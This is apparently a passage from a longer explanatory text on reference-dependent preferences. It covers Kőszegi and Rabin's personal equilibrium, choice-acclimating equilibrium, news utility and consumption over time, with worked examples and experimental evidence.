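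The name and the general definition come from Kőszegi's paper, which had circulated for several years before it appeared in 2010. His agent lives for two periods and in the first forms an expectation about the second. Her utility can depend on that expectation in any way. The expectation may bring her pleasure or anxiety, change how much effort a task takes, or serve as a reference point. In a personal equilibrium, the agent does what is best for her at that point in each period, and her expectation matches the outcomes that her later behaviour produces. Kőszegi and Rabin's PE is the special case in which the expectation serves as a reference point for gains and losses.

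### Why the best plan may fail the test

In Kőszegi's example, a woman is going to a restaurant. Her utility is 2 if she expects a light meal and eats one, and 1 if she expects a rich meal and eats one. Her utility is highest, at 3, if she expects a light meal and then surprises herself with a rich one. It is 0 if she expects a rich meal and eats a light one.

She would be better off expecting and eating a light meal than expecting and eating a rich one. But if she expects a light meal, she will want to order the rich one when the waiter comes, because it would give her a utility of 3 rather than 2. She knows this, so she cannot expect a light meal. The only PE is to expect a rich meal and eat it, which gives her a utility of 1.

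Her utility function is the same in the afternoon and the evening, but what she can still affect changes. In the afternoon, she predicts what she will order, and that prediction sets her expectation. By the time she orders, she can no longer change that expectation, so she is right to take it as given. Her order does affect her earlier expectation through her prediction, but she has no reason to consider this effect when she orders.

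Loss aversion can produce the same conflict. Suppose the person in the earlier example, who has a 50 percent chance of having to pay $100, can insure against it for $80 just before she learns the result. If she expects to insure and does, her utility is −80. If she expects to insure but declines, she pays $50 on average. Half the time she pays nothing, a gain of 80, and half the time she pays $20 more than she expected, a loss of 60 after multiplying by λ. Her average utility is −50 + 40 − 30 = −40, which is better than −80, so she declines.

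Planning to insure is therefore not a PE, so she has to expect to bear the risk. If she expects to go uninsured and does, her average utility is −100, with −50 from the average payment of $50 and −50 from gain–loss utility. She would be better off expecting to insure and doing it, but she would not follow through unless the premium were about $67 or less. Kőszegi and Rabin describe this pattern for insurance that is expensive but still worth having.

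In another of their examples, the opportunity to buy the shoes can make the agent worse off. The shoes will cost either nothing or 0.5, with equal probability. She will take them if they are free, so she expects at least a 50 percent chance of having them. This makes her unwilling to go without them at 0.5, and the only PE is to buy at both prices. But paying 0.5 when she might have paid nothing feels like a loss. If λ is large enough (above 7 when η = 1), she would be better off neither expecting to buy nor buying.

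With different prices, a λ of 3 is enough. Suppose that the shoes will cost 0.2 or 1.1 with equal probability:

| Plan | Utility in advance | PE? |
|---|---|---|
| Never buy | 0 | No |
| Buy at both prices | −0.1 | Yes |
| Buy only at 0.2 | −0.2 | Yes |

Never buying would be best, but she could not keep to that plan, because she buys at any price below 0.5 whatever she expected. If she plans to buy only at 0.2, she risks feeling the loss of shoes she had a 50 percent chance of getting. Her PPE is to buy at both prices, so she sometimes pays 1.1 for shoes worth 1 to her. She would not have bought them if she had known the price would be 1.1.

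How much the best plan conflicts with the plans an agent would follow depends partly on the form of her reference point. Shalev proves that his two kinds of equilibrium coincide when every player moves exactly once, so an agent whose reference point is a single number has no such conflict in a single decision. The insured person does have this conflict because in Kőszegi and Rabin's model she compares each outcome with everything that might have happened, which makes an expected risk especially unpleasant.

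### Whether an equilibrium exists

If no plan passed the test, the theory would make no prediction. Kőszegi shows with a numerical example that this can happen. An athlete recovering from knee surgery can train hard by herself, train with a motivating trainer, make a mediocre effort or not train at all. If she expects to use the trainer, she prefers to train by herself. If she expects to train by herself, she prefers the mediocre effort. If she expects the mediocre effort or no training, she prefers the trainer. Since she always prefers something other than what she expects to do, no definite plan is a PE.

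Sarver's slides show that with only two options and Kőszegi and Rabin's piecewise-linear gain–loss function, at least one option is always a personal equilibrium (PE). If an agent who expects F would rather switch to G, she would also stay with G if she expected it. When the options are sure outcomes, the proof of the third proposition shows that a PE exists with any number of options.

For the general case, Kőszegi proves that a personal equilibrium exists if every set of options the agent might face is convex and compact. A set of lotteries is convex if it includes every random mixture of its lotteries, such as a coin toss between two of them. Compactness rules out sets that have no limit, or in which she can get ever closer to some option without being able to choose it. Kőszegi and Rabin add that a PPE also exists under these conditions.

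The theorem offers limited reassurance because the equilibrium it guarantees may require the agent to randomise. The athlete would have to expect a particular mixture of training plans and then choose among them with exactly those probabilities, although she has no positive reason to do so. The shopper's random plan was also the worst of her three equilibria. Dean (2022), in *Where Do Reference Points Come From?*, warns students that the set of personal equilibria may be large or, without further assumptions, empty.

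The mathematics is harder for investors because they trade repeatedly and can base each trade on everything that has happened so far. Earlier work described the personal equilibria for markets with a single trading step and for complete markets, in which traders can hedge every risk. Most real markets are incomplete. Carassus and Rásonyi (2025) proved in *On the existence of personal equilibria* that both a PE and a PPE exist in a class of incomplete markets with several trading steps.

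In one model, an investor divides her money between a risky asset and a bank account that pays no interest. Price changes are bounded. At every step, the price has at least some minimum chance of rising by at least some minimum amount, and likewise of falling, so she can never make a riskless profit. Her reference point is an independent copy of her final wealth, with the same probability distribution, generated by following the same strategy in an imaginary market where prices are drawn independently. A personal equilibrium (PE) is a strategy that is optimal when the reference point is the copy generated by that same strategy.

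The proof requires a smooth gain–loss function. Carassus and Rásonyi use one that is a straight line for losses, while for gains it curves gradually below that line and never exceeds a fixed ceiling. A large loss still hurts more than an equal gain pleases, but for very small amounts the difference disappears. The theorem does not cover the function with η and λ, whose slope changes abruptly at zero, and Carassus and Rásonyi leave that case for future research.

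They also do not know whether the PPE in their market is unique. Earlier work had shown that there can be several PEs. If there were several PPEs, they would be equally good for the investor but might involve different trades, and the theory would then not predict which trades she would make. For the shopper, a tie occurs only at a price of exactly 1, and Kőszegi and Rabin say that the PPE is typically unique.

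### How much self-knowledge it takes

Rational expectations are a demanding assumption, because the shopper has to know the probability of every price and what she will do at each one. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that they have taken a realistic idea, that people can partly predict their own behaviour, to an extreme. Kőszegi defends the assumption by comparing it with game theory, where economists routinely assume that players can predict other people's beliefs and behaviour. Predicting only oneself should be easier. This is a fair reply to an economist who accepts the usual equilibrium concepts, but it isn't evidence that people can predict their own behaviour as well as the assumption requires.

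The shoe example suggests that a rough prediction is sometimes enough. At a price of 0.8, anyone who thinks she is more than one third likely to buy will strictly prefer to buy. If she put the chance at 60 percent, her prediction was wrong, because she will buy for certain, but she now has a reason to expect to buy next time. For frequent purchases, experience could lead her to a PE without any calculation. Experience would help little with a decision she makes only once, such as whether to have an operation.

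Experience might not lead her to the best PE. At a price of 1.5, a shopper who starts out more than 80 percent sure she will buy does buy, which confirms her expectation. To reach the PPE, she has to notice that another plan would also be self-fulfilling and come to expect it instead.

Kőszegi doubts that people can always choose their preferred personal equilibrium (PPE), the best of the personal equilibria (PE) available to them. A person who is pessimistic about her life may become listless and stop studying or exercising, so her life turns out as badly as she expected. More optimism would have given her the energy to do these things, and would have proved justified. Both outlooks are personal equilibria, but it is hard to believe that she could adopt the better one simply because it is better. His paper therefore relies on PE rather than PPE.

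Without a rule for selecting among equilibria, however, the theory can fit opposite results, as Dean points out about the endowment effect. If keeping a mug and trading it are both PEs, the theory fits the usual finding as long as owners expect to keep their mugs and the others expect to keep their money. It would fit the reverse finding equally well if both groups expected to trade. PPE does not help here, because it predicts that owners and non-owners will value the mug equally when they know the terms on which they can trade. If the owners expected to keep their mugs, as Kőszegi and Rabin suppose, the chance to trade came as a surprise.

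Kőszegi and Rabin also mention two errors that their model leaves out. People often judge a gain or loss in isolation, forgetting that other gains or losses may offset it, and they may underestimate how quickly they will get used to a change. Someone who makes the second mistake may predict her behaviour correctly and still choose the wrong plan, because she is guarding against a disappointment that would soon pass.

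### When expectations start to count

Kőszegi and Rabin wanted a way to add reference points to any economic model without leaving the economist anything to adjust. They concede that they did not fully achieve this, and that their model is underspecified in an important respect because it has no rule for when beliefs begin to count toward the reference point.

In the example of the shoes that cost 0.2 or 1.1, the shopper's PPE depends on when she starts thinking about buying them. If she has thought about them for weeks, her PPE is to buy even at 1.1, but if she first thinks about buying when she sees that price on the tag, her PPE is not to buy. Her tastes, her options and the price are the same in both cases. An economist who knows only whether she bought the shoes at 1.1 can therefore explain either choice by making a suitable assumption about when she started thinking about them.

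Personal equilibrium applies when the agent decides shortly before the outcome, but Kőszegi and Rabin admitted in 2007 that "shortly before" is ambiguous. They suggested that it probably best fits choices such as whether to insure a rented car or pair of skis. Kőszegi's two-period model specifies that the expectation forms before the final choice, but the periods can be of any length.

This objection does not affect the logic of PE, because the test gives a definite result once we specify what the agent was thinking about and when. But it means that a purchase or a refusal is weak evidence for or against the theory unless the observer has independent evidence about the agent's beliefs. An experimenter can obtain some of this evidence by controlling when participants learn their options.

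It also leaves open a way to manage expectations without a false belief. If the shopper thinks about the shoes for weeks, her expected utility is −0.1. If she does not think about them until she sees the price, she buys at 0.2, walks away at 1.1, and gets 0.4 on average. She would be better off not thinking about the shoes beforehand, but if she is trying not to, she has presumably already started thinking about them.

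## Lowering expectations by committing early or giving up options

A person who wants to expect less without deceiving herself has to change what will happen to her. One way is to make an irreversible choice early enough to get used to it. Someone who gives away her raffle ticket a month before the draw can no longer win, and by the day of the draw she will have stopped expecting to.

### When the reference point moves with the choice

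In a personal equilibrium (PE), the agent decides so late that she can no longer change her reference point. In 2007 Kőszegi and Rabin added choice-acclimating personal equilibrium (CPE) for decisions that an agent commits to long before the outcome, which in their view include most insurance choices. By the time the outcome arrives, she has come to expect whatever she chose. An option F is a CPE if, for every other option F′ open to her,

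U(F|F) ≥ U(F′|F′).

The test for PE has U(F′|F) on the right, because an agent who deviates at the last moment still has her old expectation.

In an earlier example, a person with a 50 percent chance of losing $100 turned down $80 insurance at the last moment, although she would have been better off expecting to buy it. If she can sign a contract weeks ahead, she compares a utility of −80 with insurance to −100 without it, and signs. Kőszegi and Rabin stress that PE and CPE assume the same preferences and differ only in whether the person can commit.

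### The price of an uncertain prospect

Under CPE, the outcome and the reference point have the same probability distribution. Gain–loss utility is therefore an average over pairs of independent draws from a single lottery, where one draw is the outcome and the other is what the agent compares it with. Suppose that the two draws differ by d. Half the time the higher one is the outcome, which gives her a gain worth ηd, and half the time the lower one is, which gives her a loss of ηλd. On average she loses η(λ − 1)d/2. If consumption utility is a straight line, the value of the lottery is

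U(F|F) = E[x] − (η(λ − 1)/2) · E|x − y|,

where x and y are the two draws. The lottery is worth its mean, minus a charge proportional to the expected gap between them.

Suppose someone offers the agent a free 40 percent chance of a prize worth 1, with η = 1 and λ = 3 as before. The mean is 0.4. The two draws differ by 1 when only one wins, which happens with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the chance is worth 0.4 − 0.48 = −0.08. Refusing it is worth 0, so she turns it down and correctly expects to receive nothing.

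The result depends on her deciding early, as the four possible combinations of expectation and choice show:

| | Expected the 40% chance | Expected nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the chance | −0.08 | 0.8 |
| Refuses it | −1.2 | 0 |

At the last moment, she can choose only within a column, and taking the chance is better in both columns, so the only PE is to expect the chance and take it. If she commits early, her expectation will match her choice, so she chooses between −0.08 and 0. She cannot get the 0.8, because that requires expecting nothing and then taking the chance.

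For a free chance p of a prize worth g, Kőszegi and Rabin obtain the value

pg[1 − (1 − p)η(λ − 1)].

The expected utility of the prospect is negative if the probability of winning, p, is below 1 − 1/(η(λ − 1)). With η = 1 and λ = 3, the agent refuses any free chance of less than 50 percent. For a prize worth 1, a 25 percent chance is the worst for her, with a value of −0.125. A very small chance does less harm because she hardly expects to win. A 75 percent chance is worth 0.375 because she usually wins.

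Refusing a free chance means choosing a dominated option, because accepting never leaves the agent with less and may leave her with more. An agent with a fixed reference point never does this, so Kőszegi and Rabin can prove that a dominated option is never a PE. Under CPE, an agent can refuse the chance for some p whenever η(λ − 1) > 1. Applicants who leave highly selective schools off their lists may be doing something similar. An AI agent that valued its prospects by the CPE formula would favour predictable outcomes.

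A delay between the choice and the draw is essential. Kőszegi and Rabin consider a choice between $10,000 in a month and a coin toss, held immediately, for $25,000 in a month. The person has a month to get used to the result of the toss, so she should compare only the averages and take the toss. By the same argument, the agent who refuses the 40 percent chance should accept it if the draw happens immediately and the prize arrives later. This argument leaves out what she feels at the moment of the draw.

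### How much loss aversion it takes

The condition η(λ − 1) > 1 is not extreme. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that it holds whenever a person's overall reaction to losses is at least twice her reaction to gains. With η = 1, a ratio above 1.5 is enough. People would then make dominated choices at the average ratio of 1.955 that Brown and colleagues found in their meta-analysis, but not at the estimate of 1.31 from financial lotteries.

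Masatlioglu and Raymond (2016), in *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence*, set η to 1 and prove that an agent with CPE preferences never prefers a dominated option if and only if 0 ≤ λ ≤ 2. Their main theorem is that CPE with λ in this range can represent a preference exactly when the preference belongs to both of two older families, quadratic utility and rank-dependent utility. In quadratic utility, the value of a lottery is an average over pairs of its outcomes. In rank-dependent utility, the agent weights each outcome by a distorted probability that depends on how the outcome ranks among the others.

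For a chance z of winning a single prize, the distorted probability is

w(z) = (2 − λ)z + (λ − 1)z².

With λ = 1.5, a 40 percent chance has a weight of 0.28. The agent knows the chance is 40 percent, but she chooses as though it were 28 percent and she had no feelings of gain or loss. An observer who sees only her choices cannot tell whether she judges the odds accurately and dislikes disappointment, or is too pessimistic about the odds and does not mind disappointment. With λ = 3, the weight is −0.08, the value of the free chance calculated above. Probabilities cannot be negative, so the weight can no longer be interpreted as a pessimistic belief once λ exceeds 2.

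The theorem also makes CPE easier to test, because data collected for the older theories now bear on it. For a loss-averse agent, the weighting function must underweight every chance of winning, and Masatlioglu and Raymond note that this conflicts with much of the existing evidence. Prospect theory, by contrast, assumes that people overweight small chances.

They also qualify Kőszegi and Rabin's suggestion that a dominated choice is an extreme case of ordinary risk aversion. A risk-averse person in this sense dislikes any change that spreads out the possible outcomes without changing their average. When λ is above 2, the agent consistently dislikes such changes only if her consumption utility is linear.

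### Evidence that people value a chance below its worst outcome

Kőszegi and Rabin cited one experimental finding as evidence that people make dominated choices. *The Uncertainty Effect* (Gneezy, List and Wu, 2006) reported data from more than 1,000 participants who valued a risky prospect at less than its worst possible outcome. CPE allows this, but for a lottery with two equally likely outcomes, it does so only if η(λ − 1) is above 2.

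Later studies disagree about how robust the finding is. In *How certain is the uncertainty effect*, participants priced lotteries in three of the same tasks, but with a physical lottery instead of a verbal description and with full information about the goods. In all three tasks, they would pay significantly more for the lottery than other participants would pay for its worse outcome. *Is an Uncertain Prospect Less Preferred Than Its Worst Possible Outcome?* (Ahler and Sood, 2023) did reproduce the effect in two larger and more representative surveys, with qualifications. One qualification concerns a phrase telling people that they are guaranteed at least the worst outcome, so some participants may have misunderstood the offer.

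Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2016), in *When Risk is Weird*, explain the uncertainty effect without disappointment. Earlier experimenters often created the risk by adding an unexplained feature to the transaction, such as asking people to buy a coin flip. Mislavsky and Simonsohn use six experiments to examine whether people dislike the unexplained feature itself. A person may well pay less for a strange offer because she wonders what is wrong with it. Given this rival explanation and a failed replication, the uncertainty effect is weak support for CPE.

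Kőszegi and Rabin also point to consumers who insure themselves heavily against modest losses. In Justin Sydnor's home insurance data, a typical customer paid about $100 a year more to lower her deductible (the part of a claim she pays herself) from $1,000 to $500, although she had only a 5 percent chance of making a claim. The lower deductible saved her $25 a year on average, so she paid a net $75 to reduce her risk. CPE with η = 1 and λ = 3 does not explain this choice, because by the formula above, the lower deductible reduces the charge for risk by only $47.50. The model predicts her choice only if η(λ − 1) is above about 3.2.

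### Staying away from the shop

An agent often cannot commit to one outcome but can choose which options she will have later. The shopper from the earlier example will face a price of either 0 or 0.5, with equal probability, for shoes worth 1 to her. The formula gives the degree of loss aversion at which she would be better off if she could not buy them.

The only PE is to buy at both prices, for any η above 0 and any λ above 1. The shopper cannot plan to refuse the shoes at both prices, because she would take them if they were free. Suppose she plans to take them only if they are free, and the price turns out to be 0.5. Paying it brings a loss of 0.5ηλ in money. Going without brings an equal loss, because she expected a 50 percent chance of getting shoes worth 1. But buying also gives her a surplus of 0.5 in consumption utility and a gain of 0.5η from having shoes she might not have had,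 so she buys.

If she expects to buy at both prices, she is certain to have the shoes, and only the payment is uncertain. She pays 0.25 on average, so her consumption utility is 0.75. Two independent draws of the price differ by 0.5 half the time, which makes the expected gap 0.25. Her utility is therefore

0.75 − η(λ − 1)/8.

If she could not buy the shoes, her utility would be 0, so she is better off without the opportunity when η(λ − 1) exceeds 6. With η = 1, the threshold is the λ of 7 mentioned earlier. At that value, she reacts four times as strongly to losses as to gains overall, which is about twice the usual estimate, so most people would be glad to have the opportunity. At the less attractive prices of 0.2 and 1.1, though, a λ of 3 was enough to make the opportunity harmful.

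Sarver describes staying at home as a way to commit to not buying. In his version, the agent works out the best plan she would actually follow in each situation, then chooses the situation whose plan is worth more. If each situation contains only one option, this procedure is the same as CPE.

A partial restriction can be worse than none. Suppose the price is again either 0 or 0.5, and λ is 9. If the shopper goes to the shop with money, her utility is −0.25. If she leaves her money at home, she can take the shoes when they are free but cannot buy them at 0.5. Her utility then falls to −1.5, because she now risks missing out on shoes she had a 50 percent chance of getting. She does best by staying away altogether, which gives her a utility of 0.

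She also has to decide early enough for her reference point to adjust. If she turns back at the door after weeks of looking forward to the shoes, she will still feel that going without them is a loss.

### Three prices for insuring the same gamble

How much an agent will pay to avoid a risk depends on when she learns of it and when she can commit. Kőszegi and Rabin calculate this for a person who has about $1 million and faces an equal chance of winning or losing $100. They use a gain–loss function with diminishing sensitivity, in which a gain counts as its square root and a loss as three times its square root. The right-hand column gives the premiums for the straight-line function with η = 1 and λ = 3.

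| Situation | Highest premium in Kőszegi and Rabin's example | With straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is a surprise, and she had expected to stay at $1 million | $9 | $25 |
| She expects the risk but decides at the last moment (PPE) | $48 | $33 |
| She expects the risk and commits early (CPE) | $71 | $100 |

She pays least for insurance when the risk is a surprise because an unexpected premium, unlike a planned one, feels like a loss, as in the earlier example of insurance for $55. She will pay the most if she can commit early, because insurance then also spares her weeks with an uncertain reference point, which would make a bad result hurt more.

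If insurance costs between $48 and $71, it is worth having, but she may not buy it at the last moment. At $60, she turns it down at the rental desk, even though going without it is as bad for her as paying $71 that she had expected to pay. Signing a contract in advance would leave her better off by the equivalent of $11.

These differences shrink when the stakes are large. For a gamble of $10,000 either way, the premium is $432 when the risk is a surprise and $757 under both PPE and CPE. They also shrink if the person already faces another risk that she cannot avoid, because a small gamble then adds little to the variation in wealth she already expects. With a background risk of up to $100 either way, the premiums for the $100 gamble fall to about $9 under PPE and $29 under CPE. With a background risk of up to $1,000, they are below $2.

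The shape of the gain–loss function also affects which free chances she refuses. If the function is linear on each side of zero, the size of the prize makes no difference, so an agent with a λ of 3 would turn down a 40 percent chance of a fortune, which is hard to believe. With the square-root function, she refuses a 40 percent chance of any prize below about $144 and accepts the same chance of a larger one. But diminishing sensitivity does not eliminate dominated choices. Masatlioglu and Raymond show that with a square-root function any degree of loss aversion produces them, because for very small prizes the feelings of gain and loss outweigh the value of the prize.

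### Whether refusing a free chance is a mistake

One reason to call the refusal a mistake is that the agent gives up something she wants, a 40 percent chance of winning 1, and gets no material benefit in return. She would even pay up to 0.08 to get rid of the ticket.

The argument for refusing is that disappointment is a real harm. Kőszegi and Rabin mention an example from Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein, in which a prisoner with a small chance of release may be worse off than one with none, because the chance makes staying in prison harder to bear. If such feelings are part of a person's welfare, she has as much reason to avoid them as any other pain. She also knows the odds, predicts her feelings correctly and chooses the option that is better for her overall, so she is not deceiving herself.

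This defence relies on her predicting those feelings correctly, and Kőszegi and Rabin doubt that people do. As described earlier, people judge gains and losses in isolation and underestimate how quickly they adapt, so Kőszegi and Rabin think a person's true welfare is probably closer to consumption utility than their model assumes. If only consumption utility mattered, a free chance could never make her worse off. They add that some people may make the opposite error and accept the chance because they do not foresee how much they will come to count on it.

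In the example, a small error in the agent's prediction of her own feelings can change the answer. She is right to refuse a 40 percent chance only if η(λ − 1) is above 1.67, and the calculation assumes that it is 2. If her feelings of gain and loss turn out to be more than one sixth weaker than she predicts, she should have accepted.

The calculation also leaves out the time she spends waiting. If each unit of the prize's expected value adds more than 0.2 to her utility while she waits, the pleasure of looking forward to it outweighs the 0.08. But waiting can also make people anxious, which would give her a further reason to refuse. Refusing a free raffle ticket is probably a mistake, because hoping is most of the fun and losing is soon forgotten. The prisoner has a much better reason to refuse, because his disappointment would last for years.

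## Surprise, avoided news and motivating goals over time

In Kőszegi and Rabin's papers of 2006 and 2007, a person feels gains and losses only when the outcome arrives. An employee may hear in March that her company is doing well and in June that it is not, but she feels no gain or loss until she compares her December bonus with what she expected. In *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2009), she feels a gain or a loss, which economists call news utility, each time her beliefs change, whether the news is about consumption today or years from now.

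### How news enters utility

Time runs in periods from 1 to T. The person's utility in period t is

u_t = m(c_t) + Σ γ_{t,τ} · n(F_{t,τ} | F_{t−1,τ}),

where the sum covers the current period and every later one. F_{t,τ} is what she believes at the end of period t about her consumption in period τ, and n is the gain–loss utility from the change in that belief since the period before. The weight γ (gamma) is 1 for news about present consumption and at most 1 for news about the future. Below, γ alone stands for the weight on news that comes one period early.

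The 2006 and 2007 papers implicitly set γ to 0. If γ is 1, bad news hurts as much in advance as on the day of consumption. Kőszegi and Rabin find an intermediate value most plausible, with news mattering more as that day approaches. They knew of almost no evidence about it.

The person compares her old and new beliefs percentile by percentile, from the worst outcome to the best. Suppose she thought $0 and $100 were equally likely. If she now thinks $20 and $120 are equally likely, she feels a gain of 20. If she now thinks $20 and $80 are equally likely, she has mixed feelings, because her worst case has improved and her best case has become worse. Under Kőszegi and Rabin's earlier method, which would compare every outcome in the old belief with every outcome in the new one, she would feel gains and losses even when her beliefs stayed the same.

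Her plans must be credible at every date, so they must be a personal equilibrium (PE) in each period, whatever has happened by then. To find such plans, she starts with the last period and works out which plans she would carry out if she expected to. In the period before, she considers only actions followed by one of those plans, and so on back to the present. Her preferred personal equilibrium (PPE) is the best of the credible plans. She can work backwards, despite the problem Kőszegi had pointed out, because she finds a set of self-fulfilling plans at each date instead of a single best action.

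### What a series of forecasts adds up to

Suppose the employee first forecasts a bonus of $60, then $80, then $50, and finally receives $70. Let γ be 1 and consumption utility equal the bonus in dollars. Her revisions are +20, −30 and +20. They add up to +10, which is the bonus minus her first forecast. In general, with forecasts f₀, f₁ and so on up to f_{T−1}, and an outcome x,

(f₁ − f₀) + (f₂ − f₁) + … + (x − f_{T−1}) = x − f₀.

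The forecasts in between cancel out, because raising one by a dollar makes the news a dollar better when she adopts that forecast and a dollar worse when she replaces it.

If she were not loss averse (λ = 1), her total gain–loss utility would be η(x − f₀). For a given outcome, she could raise this total only by lowering her first forecast, with each dollar adding η. If her first forecast were accurate, the total would average zero, however often she later revised her forecast.

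This depends on γ being 1. If there is one forecast f₁ between the first forecast f₀ and the outcome x, and early news is weighted by γ, the total is η(x − γf₀ − (1 − γ)f₁). When γ is below 1, she also gains from keeping f₁ low, because good news is worth more to her if it comes with the outcome than if it comes earlier.

With loss aversion, and γ equal to 1 again, each downward revision costs an additional η(λ − 1) per dollar. If D is the sum of all the downward revisions, her total is

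η(x − f₀) − η(λ − 1)D.

With η = 1 and λ = 3, the employee's total is 10 − 2 × 30 = −50. If she had kept her forecast at $60 until the bonus arrived, her total would have been +10.

This formula holds for any forecasts, accurate or not. If they are accurate, the first term averages zero and upward revisions are as large on average as downward ones, so D is on average half of the total movement. Each revision therefore has an expected cost of

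(η(λ − 1)/2) × its expected absolute size.

With the numbers used here, a forecast that is equally likely to rise or fall by $20 lowers her utility by 20 on average, because half the time she feels a gain of 20 and half the time a loss of 60. If her beliefs are full distributions, the size of a revision is the average gap between matching percentiles of the old and new distributions. If she learns everything in one revision, the average loss is the same as the penalty for risk under choice-acclimating personal equilibrium (CPE).

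An agent with accurate beliefs cannot gain from a low first forecast, but she can reduce the disutility of revising her forecast by revising it less often.

### Hints and answers

Kőszegi and Rabin illustrate the dislike of partial news with an outcome that is equally likely to be high or low. Suppose the employee will receive either $100 or nothing, and that a colleague can give her a tip beforehand that is correct with probability q. If she listens, her expected gain–loss utility, per dollar of the bonus, is

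−γη(λ − 1)(q − ½)/2 − η(λ − 1)q(1 − q).

The first part is the cost of the tip, and the second is the cost of finding out whether it was right. With η = 1 and λ = 3, the totals are:

| Accuracy of the tip | γ = 1 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No tip | −50 | −50 |
| 60% | −58 | −53 |
| 75% | −62.5 | −50 |
| 90% | −58 | −38 |
| 100% | −50 | −25 |

When γ is 1, she does not care how early she learns the answer, but she would rather not have a tip. A tip that is 75 percent accurate moves her forecast to $75 or $25, and the truth then moves it again by $37.50 on average. When γ is 0.5, she prefers to learn the answer early, since bad news hurts less in advance, and she accepts any tip that is more than 75 percent accurate. In general, she wants a tip only if its accuracy, q, is above ½ + γ/2, so for any γ above 0 she does not want a sufficiently weak tip.

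So news utility makes people avoid some information, but not all. A student with these preferences would happily open her exam results a week early, but would not want to hear that the examiner looked disappointed. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that when an outcome has two possible values, combining two pieces of news always makes the person better off as long as it delays neither. Learning everything immediately is at least as good as any other arrangement.

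The disutility from frequent news can become implausibly large. Suppose someone could learn about a sum of money through one revision of $100 up or down, four independent revisions of $50, or a hundred of $10. The variance of the final sum is the same, but the expected disutility is 100, 200 or 1,000. As the revisions become smaller and more numerous, the disutility grows without limit.

Kőszegi and Rabin reject this extreme conclusion, since many investors check share prices every day and many sports fans follow a match minute by minute. They attribute the conclusion mainly to the assumption that the reference point adjusts completely after one period, which is unrealistic when periods are very short. The model also ignores people's curiosity and their tendency to overlook small pieces of news.

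In the model, more news can also be harmless. Suppose the employee has just learned that her chance of the bonus has fallen from 80 to 50 percent. A rumour that would move it to 60 or 40 percent can only make her loss smaller or larger, not turn it into a gain. Both changes count at the same rate, so they cancel out on average. The rumour also leaves less for her to learn later, so she wants to hear it. Someone who would rather not think about her pension may therefore look up all the details once she has received one unavoidable letter about it.

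### Evidence on frequent feedback

In 2009 Kőszegi and Rabin knew of no study that had directly tested whether people dislike piecemeal information. Their indirect evidence came mainly from an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters. Participants repeatedly decided how much of $2 to bet on a lottery. They had a two-thirds chance of losing the bet, and otherwise the lottery paid 2.5 times the bet. Some participants chose a bet and saw the result every round, while others chose a bet for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result. Those who saw every result bet much less, even in the first round.

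The first group also had more chances to change their bets, but a later experiment by Charles Bellemare and colleagues separated the two influences and found that feedback frequency explained most of the difference. Michael Haigh and John List found a larger difference among professional traders than among students. These results fit news utility, but they also fit an older explanation, that people mistakenly judge each bet in isolation.

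Kőszegi and Rabin argue that judging a bet in isolation is not always a mistake. A $10 loss hardly changes what a person can consume over her lifetime, and larger risks will probably swamp it. But if she learns about the loss separately, it is still bad news, and her other risks do not soften it. If she learned the results of all her risks together, she should be almost indifferent to a small additional one. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge, however, that people in experiments have judged two gambles separately even when they knew they would hear both results at once, which their model cannot explain.

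### Spending before expectations catch up

A person who can affect the outcome may try to give herself good news. Suppose a consumer has $9,000 to spend over two periods and earns no interest on savings. Spending $4,500 in each period is best for her, and if she plans to do this and follows that plan, she feels no gains or losses.

When the first period arrives, her expectation of spending $4,500 is fixed. Spending an extra dollar now gives her the dollar's ordinary value of 1 plus a gain of 1. It also leaves her a dollar less for later, which reduces her utility by 1 through lower consumption and by 3γ through bad news. If γ is 0.2, she gets 2 and gives up 1.6, so she spends more. In general, she departs from the best plan if γ is below 1/λ.

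She can foresee this, so she cannot expect to spend $4,500. If her consumption utility is logarithmic (an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much), the best plan she would actually follow is to spend $5,000 now and $4,000 later. Because she already expects to spend the $5,000, it gives her no pleasant surprise, and she divides her money less well than if she had split it equally. She would pay to commit herself to the equal split. Kőszegi and Rabin credit this result to Rebecca Stone, who obtained it in 2005 by implicitly setting γ to 0.

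The overspending resembles present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate, even though the consumer's preferences are the same in both periods. It does not require loss aversion. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.2, she behaves exactly like a present-biased person who values all later consumption at 60 percent of present consumption. Loss aversion reduces the overspending because it makes the bad news about the second period hurt more.

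That restraint is weaker when she does not know how much money she will have. Suppose γ = 0.5. If she knows that she has $9,000, an extra dollar now adds 2 and a dollar less later takes away 2.5, so she keeps to the equal split. Now suppose that her wealth varies widely and she learns just before spending that it is $9,000, the median. Half of the amounts she thought she might spend in each period are above the planned amount and half are below, so an extra dollar now adds 3 and a dollar less later takes away only 2. She spends $5,400 and keeps $3,600. Kőszegi and Rabin show that under this uncertainty she overspends at every level of wealth whenever γ is below 1. They suggest that people may make rigid budgets because a definite plan is easier to keep.

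A consumer with γ = 0.5 who was certain of having $9,000 and unexpectedly receives a little more will spend all the extra money at once, because a gain in present consumption is more pleasant than news of a gain in future consumption. If she unexpectedly loses a little, she will keep spending $4,500 now and cut back later, when she has come to expect the cut. With logarithmic utility, this holds for gains of up to $1,500 and losses of up to about $1,690. She divides larger surprises between the two periods.

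A consumer who has known all along that her second-period income is uncertain saves more. The same fluctuation in dollars changes her utility less when she has more to spend, so saving makes possible losses less painful. But if she first learns of the uncertainty when she is about to spend, a small risk will not make her save more, because saving more would mean spending less than she had expected.

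### Spending over a lifetime

In *Expectations-Based Reference-Dependent Life-Cycle Consumption*, the economist Michaela Pagel (2017) applies these preferences to a person's whole working life and retirement to explain three patterns in household spending. Spending responds too little to a change in income at first and then catches up. It also rises early in adult life and falls later, and it drops at retirement.

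The delayed response comes from the same wish to let expectations adjust. After a bad year, the consumer puts off part of the cut in spending because her expectations for this year are fixed, while those for next year will fall. After a good year, she saves part of the increase in income, unlike the consumer with a surprise windfall. She always expected her income to vary, so she is already spending more than she thought likely. Another dollar of spending then adds a small gain instead of reducing a loss, so she is more willing to save.

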